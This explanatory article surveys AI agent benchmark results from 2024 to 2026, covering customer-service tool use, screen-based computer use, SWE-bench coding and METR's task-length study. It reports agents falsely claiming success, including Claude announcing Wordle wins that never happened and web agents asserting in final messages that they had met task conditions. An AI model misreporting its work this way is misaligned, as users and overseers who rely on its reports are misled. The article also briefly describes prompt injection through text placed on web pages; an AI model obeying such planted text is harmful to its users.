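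The developers have since corrected the tasks twice. For *τ²-Bench* (2025), reviewers ran a simulation of each task and rewrote unclear instructions. *τ²-Bench* also added a telecoms test in which the customer must also use tools, as in a real troubleshooting call. In March 2026, Sierra's *τ³-Bench* added fixes from an audit by Amazon and from other contributors, including Anthropic.

*Veritas* (2026), an audit published in November, found problems remaining in the 2025 version. On some tasks, the check still gave the same result for a correct run and for doing nothing. On 33 other tasks, it rejected doing nothing but accepted at least one slightly wrong result. On average, it rejected only 53% of the slightly wrong results tested on those 33 tasks.

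### Scores on the newer tests

Sierra reports that leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of airline, retail and telecoms tasks in a single attempt. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% on the telecoms test. The corrected tasks may explain some of the rise since 2024, but they can't explain all of it, since agents also do well on telecoms.

Sierra added a harder banking test in March 2026. The agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 internal documents, and some of its tools appear only in those documents. To handle a disputed payment, it might need to find the right policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. GPT-5.2 passed 25.5% of tasks in a single attempt and 9.3% on all four attempts (pass^4). Even when Sierra gave the model exactly the documents it needed, it passed only about 40%.

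By May, the best single-attempt score had risen to 37.4%, according to Barres (2026), a member of the τ-bench team. ZenML's *LLMOps database* attributes this score to GPT-5.5 and lists its pass^4 as 20.6%. Its pass^4 is therefore 55% of its single-attempt score, compared with 49% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 2024 airline tasks. Models can now do harder tasks, but they are still about as inconsistent as before on tasks at the edge of their ability.

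Speech adds further errors. In Sierra's voice test, agents completed 26% to 38% of tasks in realistic conditions, with background noise and interruptions, while text agents that reason before replying completed about 85%. Voice agents often failed at the start of a call, when they misheard a name or email address and couldn't verify the customer's identity.

The newest test in the series, *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, September 2026), requires an AI agent to build a customer-service agent. It gives the AI agent a company's records, a client it can question and a limited budget, then tests the finished product on simulated customers. The models searched the records only superficially, asked the client almost no questions and usually delivered the first design that ran.

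## Could they operate a computer through its screen?

The agents on τ-bench had tools that developers had written for them, but most software offers none. If a railway has only a website, an agent has to read the page and click on it as a person would. In 2024 agents usually failed at this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading commercial model for this kind of work, completed at most 22% of the tasks on OSWorld, a test of ordinary desktop work on which people scored 72%. In an independent test on live websites, agents from 2024 completed about 30% of tasks. By August 2026, the best single model scored 86% on a repaired version of OSWorld.

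### What a click involves

The model in the train example gives the search tool a date and gets back a list of fares. On the website, it has to find the date box, work out its position on the screen, click there and check that a calendar opened. A faulty tool call produces an error message, but a click that misses a button usually produces nothing, so the model has to detect from the next picture that the screen hasn't changed.

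Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* explains how Claude operated a computer through its screen. Software around the model sent it a screenshot, and Claude counted how many pixels across and down to move the cursor. Anthropic found that models struggled to give mouse commands until it trained them to count pixels accurately. It trained Claude on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and was surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software.

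Claude could not yet drag or zoom. It saw the screen as a series of still pictures, so it could miss a notification that appeared and vanished between two of them. While Anthropic was recording demonstrations, Claude clicked to stop a long screen recording and lost all the footage. In another demonstration, it left a coding task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

The size of the screenshot can also affect where a click lands. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude*, written for later models, gives a limit of 1.15 million pixels, above which the system shrinks the image before the model sees it. A screenshot of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels would shrink to about 1,430 × 804. A button 1,500 pixels from the left edge of the screen would then be 1,117 pixels from the left edge of the shrunken image. If the scaffold didn't convert the model's coordinates back,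 it would click 383 pixels too far to the left.

An agent can avoid some of the difficulty of finding things on the screen by reading text instead. Browsers and operating systems can supply an accessibility tree, a structured list of the items on the screen that exists mainly for screen readers. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gave each item a number, so a button might appear as "[1582] Add to Cart" and the model could write "click [1582]". The model then only has to choose from a list, not locate the button on the screen. But *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the raw tree for a desktop ran to millions of tokens and had to be filtered heavily. Some programs also don't provide a usable tree.

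### WebArena and OSWorld

WebArena tests agents on working copies of four kinds of website: a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and the administration pages of an online store. It also includes a map, a calculator, a notepad and a copy of Wikipedia. The researchers host everything themselves, so the sites can't change unexpectedly or block the agent. The 812 tasks come from 241 templates. In one task, the agent must find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, plan an efficient route between them on the map and write the route into a file on the code-hosting site.

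To score tasks that change something, a program inspects the site's database or pages. For questions, it checks for an exact answer or required phrases, and where wording can vary, GPT-4 judges whether the answer means the same as the correct one. The best GPT-4 agent scored 14.41% when the benchmark was released, while people scored 78.24%.

OSWorld, released in April 2024, covers the whole desktop. Its 369 tasks run on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, with programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. Many of the tasks come from forums and tutorials. Most tasks require one program, but 101 require several. Thirty are impossible, usually because the program lacks the requested feature, and the agent passes these only by reporting that it can't do them. A script checks the final state of the machine and sometimes gives partial credit.

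Models scored between 0.99% and 12.24%, with at most 15 steps per task. The form of the input made a large difference:

| Model | Screenshot | Accessibility tree | Both | Screenshot with numbered boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (GPT-4V where images are involved) | 5.3% | 12.2% | 12.2% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 11.4% | 11.2% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.4% | 4.8% | 5.1% | 7.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.4% | not tested | 4.4% | 6.7% |

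The OpenAI models did more than twice as well with the accessibility tree as with the screenshot, and giving them both was no better than the tree alone. The tree lists each item's position, so much of their trouble with screenshots was probably in finding the right spot. But Gemini did slightly worse with the tree, so switching to text did not help every model. Drawing a numbered box around each item helped some models, but in a spreadsheet with hundreds of cells, the boxes clutter the screen.

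Even with the tree, the best model failed seven tasks in eight. Xie and colleagues found that agents repeated actions, could not cope with unexpected windows and didn't know basic features of the programs. GPT-4's scores with the tree ranged from 3.0% on tasks that involved several programs and 3.6% on office software up to 26.5% on coding and image-editing software. People scored between 70% and 75% on every group of tasks.

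### From Claude's computer use to Operator

The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9% on OSWorld from screenshots alone, about twice the 7.7% of the next-best model that used only screenshots. According to Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, its score rose to 22% with a better prompt and a limit of 50 steps instead of 15. Anthropic made both changes at once, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. The score on office tasks rose from 7.7% to 17.9%, but the score on tasks that involved several programs rose only from 7.9% to 10.9%. These scores are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the overall 22% is 17.8% to 26.2%.

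Because Claude read the text on the screen, anyone who could put text there could try to divert it from the user's task, for example by placing instructions on a web page. This attack is called prompt injection. Anthropic trained Claude to resist it, but still advised developers to run Claude on a separate virtual machine, restrict the sites it could visit and have a person supervise sensitive tasks.

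Google's December browser agent, Project Mariner, adds little to the evidence for 2024. Perez-Cruz and Shin (2025) chose Claude for the tests in *Putting AI agents through their paces on general tasks*, a study for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), partly because Mariner was not widely available.

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025, so its performance is a useful guide to how far the field had moved by the end of 2024. It combined GPT-4o's ability to read images with reinforcement learning on using screens. Shekkizhar and Cosentino (2025), in *AGI Is Coming... Right After AI Learns to Play Wordle*, quote OpenAI's scores for the underlying model: 38.1% on OSWorld, 58.1% on WebArena and 87% on WebVoyager, a test on live websites.

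The OSWorld team later reran that model on the repaired tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, lists it at 26.0% with 15 steps, 31.3% with 50 and 30.5% with 100. These scores are below OpenAI's figure but far above GPT-4o's score of about 5%. As with search, the main gain came from training a model for the work. Allowing 100 steps instead of 50 did not help, presumably because an agent stuck at step 50 is usually still stuck at step 100.

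Scores on WebArena appear to have risen even more steeply, from 14.41% to 58.1% in 18 months, but its official checks could be too strict. In a sample of WebArena runs, human reviewers judged that GPT-4o had succeeded in 42.3%, while the official checks passed only 25.6%. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) takes these figures from an earlier study of automatic graders.

### Why WebVoyager scores were so high

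By early 2025, several developers were reporting scores near 90% on WebVoyager. Xue and colleagues did not think these scores meant that agents had almost mastered the web, and they built a harder test, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live websites. At least two people reviewed every run, and a third settled disagreements.

Four agents from 2024 scored almost the same: 30.7% for SeeAct, 30.0% for Browser Use, 29.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with computer use and 28.0% for Agent-E. SeeAct was a simple agent from early in the year, so the newer scaffolds of 2024 brought no measurable improvement on these tasks. Two products from 2025 did much better, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scoring 56.3% and Operator 61.3%.

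The two tests gave such different results partly because WebVoyager's tasks were easier. They covered only 15 websites, and a language model wrote many of the tasks. The researchers built a crude agent that typed a query into Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there, without otherwise using the website. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web, and only 3% of the hard tasks in that second sample. In the main experiment, they told the agents not to use Google and started each one on the relevant site.

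WebVoyager also used a language model as its judge. The judge read the agent's final message along with the screenshots, and agents sometimes claimed in that message to have met conditions they hadn't. Browser Use's developers had relied on this judge for their high score, but when it judged Browser Use on the new tasks, it agreed with the human reviewers only 71.3% of the time. Even if every disagreement had favoured the agent, the judge would have raised Browser Use's score from 30% to only about 59%. So unless the judge was much more lenient on WebVoyager's own tasks, the fact that those tasks were easier must explain a large part of the difference.

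Agents did make progress, although "illusion" is a fair description of the 90% scores. Operator scored twice as high as the 2024 agents under the same human grading. It used a site's filters where other agents typed long search phrases, and it went back to check the conditions of the task. However, it was slow and took 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed. Of its errors, 57.7% involved filters and sorting, such as setting the wrong price range. In the train booking, it could make this kind of error by leaving the arrival time at "any" and buying the £39 ticket that arrives two minutes after noon.

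Online-Mind2Web is also biased because it excludes websites that test whether a visitor is human, where agents would have failed more often. Cost is another limit. When *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* ran the benchmark later in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% with the Browser Use scaffold and 36.7% with SeeAct, a difference of ten tasks. The Browser Use run cost $1,577 and the SeeAct run cost $246.

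### Sixty-three games of Wordle

Wordle, a simple game, can show what happens during a failure, which success rates don't. A player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word. After each guess, a letter's tile turns green if the letter is in the right place, yellow if it belongs elsewhere and grey if it isn't in the word. Perez-Cruz and Shin had Claude play the *New York Times* version through its computer-use feature on 63 days between November 2024 and January 2025.

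Claude handled much of the website well. It accepted the privacy settings, closed the instructions and started the game. If a click failed, it often tried again or worked out that it had to dismiss another banner first. But it solved only 17 of the puzzles. It recognised its loss in four games and falsely reported a win in the other 42.

The game of 29 December shows how this happened. After three guesses had shown that the word contained an A, Claude tried WALK, which the game rejected because it has only four letters. Claude then typed MASH without deleting WALK. Only the M fitted, which left WALKM in the row. Nothing Claude typed after that registered, including DASH, MATCH and HAPPY. It then announced that it had won with HAPPY, although that word had never appeared on the board.

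Two further experiments separated reading the screen from playing the game. The chatbot version of the same model solved 34 of the 63 puzzles when it was given a cropped picture of the board and more detailed instructions, but on 16 occasions it still falsely claimed to have won. When o1 received the colours as accurate text, it played about as well as a skilled person. When it received pictures, it misread fewer than 2% of the tiles but failed 13 games.

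Small reading errors compound over a game, much as wrong tool calls do over a conversation. A model with an independent 1% chance of misreading each tile would make at least one error in 18% of 20-tile games. o1 failed 21% of its games. In seven of the 13 failures, it wrote that the feedback was contradictory but did not look at the picture again, which a person would probably have done.

Shekkizhar and Cosentino later found an even lower success rate, 5.36%, when Operator's model played about 200 games of Wordle. It described the colours of a whole row correctly in 42% of first guesses and 6% of fifth guesses. It made the most errors on grey tiles, which it often reported as yellow or green. In some games it misread all five tiles as green, the sign of a win, and stopped playing. Yet it could name colours in simple grids. The researchers suspect that its software cut each screenshot into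 four squares, with the boundaries running through the middle of the board, but they could not inspect the model to confirm this.

Operator's model had a much higher OSWorld score than Claude but did far worse at Wordle. The two Wordle studies used different words and prompts, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but they show how poorly an average score can predict performance on a particular screen. Wordle is also an unusual test, since few jobs depend on reading the colours of small tiles, and Perez-Cruz and Shin did not measure how people would do under the same conditions. The false reports of success are more worrying than the low scores, because a user who isn't watching the screen has to rely on them. For example, an agent that reports a completed booking after the payment page rejected the card is worse than one that reports the failure.

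### Above the human score on OSWorld

OSWorld has changed since 2024. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), from the benchmark's creators at XLANG Lab, describes how about ten people spent two months fixing more than 300 reported problems. Websites had changed or begun to block bots, instructions were vague, and checkers rejected valid solutions. The designers had marked one task, adding a background to a code editor, as impossible, but an agent could do it by installing an extension. The team also began running many machines at once in the cloud, an idea taken from Windows Agent Arena, a similar benchmark for Windows, where it had cut testing time from more than ten hours to 20 minutes.

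The best system scored about 61% on the repaired tasks in July 2025. Yutori lists a score of 72.6% in December 2025 as the first above the human score of 72.36%. The agent that achieved it made ten attempts at each task and chose between them. By 7 August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% in a single run of up to 100 steps, using only screenshots. An agent from the company Intelligence Indeed that could also run code had reached 90.2%.

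These agents did not necessarily use computers better than people do. The human testers were computer science students with basic software skills who had not used the programs before. Half of the tasks took them less than two minutes, though some took 15 minutes or more. Their 72.36% is therefore a score for capable beginners, and someone who edits images every day would probably do better on the GIMP tasks. The students also worked on the tasks before the faults were repaired, and XLANG Lab kept using their score as the comparison afterward. In the same study, students got 88% of 100 WebArena tasks right, ten points above that benchmark's own human baseline.

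OSWorld's tasks are modest. Epoch AI reviewed the 361 tasks that most testers use, which exclude eight that need Google Drive. It found that a typical task, such as filling the background of an image that is already open, takes about six actions. About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, where the user types commands. In another 30%, the agent can replace much of the clicking with commands or a short program. A model that fills blank cells with a Python script gets the same credit as one that uses the spreadsheet's menus, so part of the rise in scores reflects better programming.

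Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, even after the repairs. One checker accepts any reduction in a spreadsheet's zoom level, so an agent passes even if it shrinks the cells until nobody can read them. Other tasks require the agent to guess what the writer meant. An agent told to "align" a text box to the right could move either the box or the text inside it, and the two reviewers disagreed about whether the instruction was clear enough to be fair. With this many doubtful tasks, the difference between 86% and 90% is weak evidence of which agent is better.

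XLANG Lab released a harder successor, OSWorld 2.0, in June 2026. According to Epoch AI, it has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, and each task has many checkpoints instead of a single pass or fail. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 5 fully completes 44.33% of the tasks and has an average partial score of 77.67%. It therefore earns an average of about 60% of the credit on the tasks it doesn't finish: (77.67 − 44.33) / (100 − 44.33) ≈ 0.60.

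## Could they do software engineering?

Software engineering was what the agents of 2024 did best. Programmers work mostly with text files and typed commands, so an agent can do the job without finding and clicking buttons on a screen. In October 2023, the best model resolved about 2% of the bugs and feature requests in SWE-bench, the standard test. By the end of 2024, the best released models resolved about 49% of a cleaner and easier selection of those tasks. But the test only runs certain automatic checks, and later research suggests that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed.

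### Why coding agents advanced first

Language models can read and write programs directly because programs are text. When a command fails, it usually returns an error message, often with the number of the faulty line.

Programmers also write unit tests, small programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the expected one. An agent can run them after every change. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), about the company's coding agent Devin, describes a case in which the bug report contained a mistake. Devin followed the report and inserted a line that used a variable before the program had defined it. It then ran the tests, read the errors and corrected the line. If the correction had failed, Devin could have restored the old file. Tests can also score a model's attempts in the kind of reinforcement learning that produced o1.

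Training data was plentiful because open-source projects publish their code, bug reports and fixes. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected 19,000 pairs of reports and fixes from 37 projects and trained two models on them. Each model fixed only 0.7% of the test tasks, so this kind of data was not enough by itself.

### How a bug report becomes a test task

SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users report bugs or request features in posts called issues. Someone then proposes a change, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it into the code if they approve.

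Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the new tests with and without the fix, and kept a task only if the fix made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks.

The agent gets the issue, averaging 195 words, and the code from before the fix, averaging 438,000 lines. A program then applies the agent's changes, known as a patch, and runs the tests that the human fix had turned from fail to pass, which the agent never sees. It also runs older tests, a median of 51, to check that the rest of the software still works. The patch must pass all of these tests. The human fixes changed 33 lines on average, so finding the right lines is a large part of the work.

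### One bug from start to finish

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues built an agent called SWE-agent and, in a 2024 paper of the same name, published complete records of some of its runs. One task concerned pylint, a program that checks Python code for problems. Pylint can flag comments that start with chosen tags, such as TODO, but a user had found that it ignored tags made entirely of punctuation. Given the tags "YES" and "???", it flagged the comment "YES: yes" but missed "???: no".

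With GPT-4 Turbo as its model, the agent took these steps:

1. Create a test file containing the two comments.
2. Run pylint on the file, which confirms the bug.
3. Search the code for "--notes", the name of the relevant option. The search tool mistakes the dashes for a setting of its own and returns an error.
4. Repeat the same search and get the same error.
5. Search for "notes" instead, which finds 24 matches, nine of them in one file.
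6. Open that file and scroll to the lines that build the pattern for recognising tags.
7. Change the end of the pattern.
8. Run pylint again, which now flags both comments.
9. Delete the test file and submit the patch.

The old pattern required a word boundary after the tag. A boundary exists only where a letter, digit or underscore meets some other character, so there is none between a question mark and a colon. The agent's pattern accepts any character after the tag except a letter, digit or underscore, while the human fix accepts only a colon, a space or the end of the line. Both patches pass the tests, but a comment that starts with four question marks would trigger only the agent's version.

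A second run went worse. The agent reproduced a bug in SymPy, a package for algebra, and found the right part of the code after several clumsy searches. It then scrolled through hundreds of lines until it ran out of budget.

### Three sets of tasks, three sets of scores

SWE-bench scores from 2024 come from three sets of tasks: the full set, SWE-bench Lite, and SWE-bench Verified. Lite has 300 tasks that are more self-contained, which the benchmark's creators chose to make testing cheaper and less daunting. Verified, released in August 2024, has 500 tasks that people have checked.

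| Date | System | Full set | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2, no agent loop | 1.96% | 3.0% | |
| March 2024 | Devin | 13.86% (sample) | | |
| May 2024 | SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo | 12.47% | 18.0% | |
| Early August 2024 | Best on the public leaderboard | 20% | 43% | |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o with the Agentless scaffold | 16% | | 33.2% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | | | 49% |
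| December 2024 | o1 | | | 48.9% |
| December 2024 | o3 (announced only) | | | 71.7% |

Claude 2 had to write its patch in one attempt, using files picked by a search program. Even when given the correct files, it fixed only 4.8% of issues. Most of the improvement in early 2024 came from letting models explore the code and try out changes. GPT-4 Turbo went from 1.31% without an agent loop to 12.47% with SWE-agent, and Claude 3 Opus went from 3.79% to 10.46%.

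Devin fixed 79 (about 14%) of the 570 randomly chosen tasks that Cognition tested it on. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 11% to 17%, so this result does not show that Devin was better than the free SWE-agent that followed it.

The switch to Verified makes later progress look faster than it was. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 programmers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, with three reviewing each task. The company discarded 68.3% of them, usually because one of the three thought the issue too vague or the tests unfair. In one such task, the issue was that a function ignored a setting, but to pass, the agent had to produce a warning in the exact words programmers had agreed on in a discussion it could not see.

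GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the full set to 33.2% on Verified with no change to the model. Part of the rise came from Verified's larger share of easy tasks. Reviewers estimated that fewer than 10% of its tasks would take an experienced programmer more than an hour. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as they should if the filter had removed impossible ones. Claude's 49% should therefore be compared with the previous best on Verified, which Anthropic gives as 45%, rather than with the 20% on the full set two months earlier.

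### How much the interface mattered

Yang and colleagues argued that language models need different software from people, much as programmers need more than a bare command line. They gave GPT-4 Turbo a viewer that shows 100 numbered lines of a file at a time and a command that replaces a range of lines and displays the result. If an edit would introduce a syntax error, the software discards it and explains why. On Lite, the model fixed 18.0% of tasks with this interface and 11.0% with an ordinary command line. They then changed one feature at a time:

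| Version of SWE-agent | Lite |
|---|---|
| Complete | 18.0% |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0% |
| Full history kept in the context | 15.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search shows one result at a time | 12.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |

The agent did worse with a familiar kind of search tool, which steps through results one by one, than with no search tool at all. It tended to look at every match and exhaust its budget. Three percentage points on SWE-bench Lite is only nine tasks, so some of the smaller differences may be luck, but the agent solved 23 fewer tasks without the edit command.

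The syntax check helped because early mistakes tended to lead to more mistakes. When the agent tried to make an edit, it eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but after one failed attempt its chance of eventually succeeding fell to 57.2%. Successful runs took a median of 12 steps, while failed ones averaged 21, so Yang and colleagues doubted that a bigger budget would help much.

By October, a stronger model could work with less guidance. Anthropic's scaffold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the model only a command line and an editing tool, and let it decide the order of its steps. The editing tool replaced a passage only if the text the model quoted occurred exactly once in the file, and otherwise returned an error. Anthropic observed that the new model corrected itself more often than older models, and tried different solutions instead of repeating a mistake as they had. Some successful runs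 took hundreds of turns.

Scores still depended on the set-up. A Princeton leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified*, lists the same Claude model at 38.0%, 11 points below Anthropic's figure. That run cost $67 for the whole benchmark, or about 13 cents a task, which suggests it included few of the very long attempts Anthropic describes.

### Machine-learning engineering

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024), a benchmark that OpenAI released in October, tested larger, more open-ended work than fixing a bug. It used 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the model that makes the best predictions from a dataset. One competition asks for predictions of how quickly mRNA vaccines degrade. The agent had 24 hours and a machine with one graphics processor to train a model and submit its predictions. It earned a medal if its score would have won one on the original leaderboard.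 That means finishing in the top 10% in a contest with 1,000 or more teams, or the top 40% in one with fewer than 250.

The best agent, o1-preview with a scaffold called AIDE, won medals in 16.9% of the competitions. With the same scaffold, GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% and the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7.6%. AIDE was built for Kaggle and kept prompting the model to improve its solution until time ran out. With two general-purpose scaffolds, GPT-4o won medals in only 4.4% and 0.8% of the competitions. Those scaffolds often stopped early, sometimes within minutes. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) still finds dramatic differences between scaffolds running the same model.

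More attempts helped o1-preview, raising the share of competitions in which it won a medal from 16.9% with one try to 34.1% with eight. If every attempt had an independent 16.9% chance, the eight-try figure would be about 77%, so the agent must have been winning in many of the same competitions each time. More hardware made no clear difference. GPT-4o did about as well with no graphics processor as with one. When Chan and colleagues gave it a second, they found no sign in the logs they read that it had tried to use the extra processor.

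The agents did well when a standard method worked but had trouble recovering from mistakes. They crashed their runs by filling the machine's memory and rarely considered how long their code would take to run. Many of their submissions were invalid, even though they had a tool to check them and had been told to use it.

The Kaggle competitions and many winning solutions were public, so the models could have learned them in training. Chan and colleagues rewrote all the descriptions to make the competitions hard to recognise, and GPT-4o's medal rate hardly changed (8.4%, against 8.5% with the original descriptions). This is decent evidence against simple recall, though the model could still have picked up general strategies from past winners. Kaggle provides a clear question, clean data and a scoring rule, which researchers often have to produce themselves.

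### What a passing patch was worth

SWE-bench has the same problem with public solutions, and the evidence there is worse, although early checks were reassuring. Claude 2 did almost as well on issues fixed in 2023 or later (4.23%) as on older ones (4.87%), even though it was less likely to have seen the newer fixes. Cognition deleted all later versions of the code before testing Devin, then read through Devin's successful runs to check that it hadn't looked up the answers.

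In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had all memorised at least some of the tasks. OpenAI had GPT-5 question each model for up to 15 turns to draw out what it remembered. Gemini reproduced one fix from the task's ID alone. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them it recalled a setting that the issue never mentioned from the software's release notes.

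OpenAI did not test the models of 2024 in this way, so nobody can say how much memorization contributed to their scores. It is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because Claude 2 had probably seen much of the same code, and GPT-4 Turbo's score rose almost tenfold when the same model was given an agent loop.

The same audit covered 138 Verified tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One test imports a function by a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct fix fails if it uses any other name. These faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed". These faults matter most for later models, because an agent that could not guess hidden requirements would struggle to get past about 84%, and the best released agents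 in 2024 scored far below that.

Tests can also be too lenient. The evaluation group METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects review 265 AI-written patches that had passed the tests. It mixed in human fixes that the projects had already merged, without telling the maintainers which patches were human. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR adjusted the AI results to account for their strictness. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches. Some were badly written, some broke other code and some did not fix the bug.

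The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, while a human contributor can revise a patch after criticism. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The comparison also favors the agents in one way, since the maintainers agreed to overlook missing tests. The only 2024 model in the study was the June Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had 30 passing patches. If maintainers would merge the same proportion of the October version's passing patches without changes, its 49% score would fall to roughly 25%.

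OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation.

### Rewriting a whole program in 2026

Agents now take on jobs thousands of times larger than a typical SWE-bench fix. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, to Rust from another programming language. Vaughan (2026) reports that the rewrite is about a million lines long and that no person typed any of the code. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

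Rewriting a program suits agents unusually well because the old program defines what the new one must do, and its tests can check the result. According to Vaughan, agents first mapped how the parts of Bun depended on one another, then translated the files in parallel and used the compiler's error messages to correct each part until it compiled. Willison (2026) also points to trial runs and to reviews in which agents looked for faults.

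The new version passed 99.8% of the existing tests. But Vaughan reports that it contained 13,365 "unsafe" blocks, where code can bypass some of the checks that Rust, the new language, uses to prevent memory errors. The tests did not reveal this weakness, which matters because Sumner wanted the rewrite partly to stop worrying about crashes. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has still run on the new Bun since June. Sumner says startup became 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise hardly anyone noticed.

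## How long a task could they complete?

Agents took thousands of steps to move Bun to Rust, but the agents of 2024 usually went wrong much sooner. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a study by the evaluation group METR, estimates that o1 had an even chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person 39 minutes, and GPT-4o one that takes nine minutes. For an 80% chance, the task had to be four to six times shorter. By May 2026, the test was too easy to measure the limits of the best models.

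### Why a long task is hard even when its steps are easy

Suppose an agent is planning a season of travel for a sports team, and it gets each search, booking and spreadsheet entry right 99% of the time. If mistakes are independent and any one of them ruins the plan, the agent's chance of getting through n steps is 0.99^n, which is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long a task can be before an agent's success rate falls to a given level, s. If p is the chance of getting one step right, that length is ln(s)/ln(p) steps. The success rate reaches 50% after 69 steps if p is 99%, after 138 steps if p is 99.5% and after 693 steps if p is 99.9%. The improvement from 99% to 99.5% would look like noise on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task that the agent can do.

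Real agents differ from this formula in two ways. They can notice and fix a mistake, as SWE-agent did when it reworded a failed search, so one bad step doesn't necessarily make them fail the task. But their accuracy can also drop as the task goes on.

Sinha and colleagues tested the second possibility with a task that needs no planning and no outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "table" is 14 and "river" is −30, the totals are 14 and then −16. In the first experiment, the models had to answer without a chain of thought.

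The five largest of the seven models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, a model's chance would have taken about 69 turns to fall to 50%.

To find out why, the researchers altered the record of each model's earlier answers before asking for the next one. Even with a fully correct record, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so the length of the context caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning. Language models are trained to predict likely continuations of a text, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another one. Very large models were almost perfectly accurate with long, error-free records, but wrong answers still lowered their accuracy.

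Prompting ordinary models to write a chain of thought did not remove the effect of earlier errors. But Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before each answer were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why. Deleting the history helped the other models, but telling them to check their work only partly solved the problem.

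Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, could not reliably add up the numbers for even four words when it had to answer immediately. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, could do so for more than 100 words, and GPT-5 for 2,176. Sinha and colleagues did not test o1, but these results suggest one reason it could handle longer tasks than GPT-4o.

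The researchers also think the Tower of Hanoi failures in the dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking" were of this kind, because the models followed the correct procedure for many moves before they slipped. That seems right, though the adding task is very artificial. An agent with a calculator would never do it this way, and the scoring gives no credit to a model that corrects itself. The researchers also report self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including GAIA and ALFWorld.

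### METR's study

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person, so it can compare a quick lookup with a day of programming on the same scale. In the first version of its study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest time horizon, at around 50 minutes. The revised version adds o3, at about 110 minutes.

The study uses 170 tasks from three sources. Sixty-six are single actions that take a software developer at most 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97, from the HCAST collection, take between a minute and 30 hours. They include fixing the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) and working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another (56 minutes). The last seven, from the RE-Bench collection, are machine-learning research problems that take about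 eight hours each. A program scores every task.

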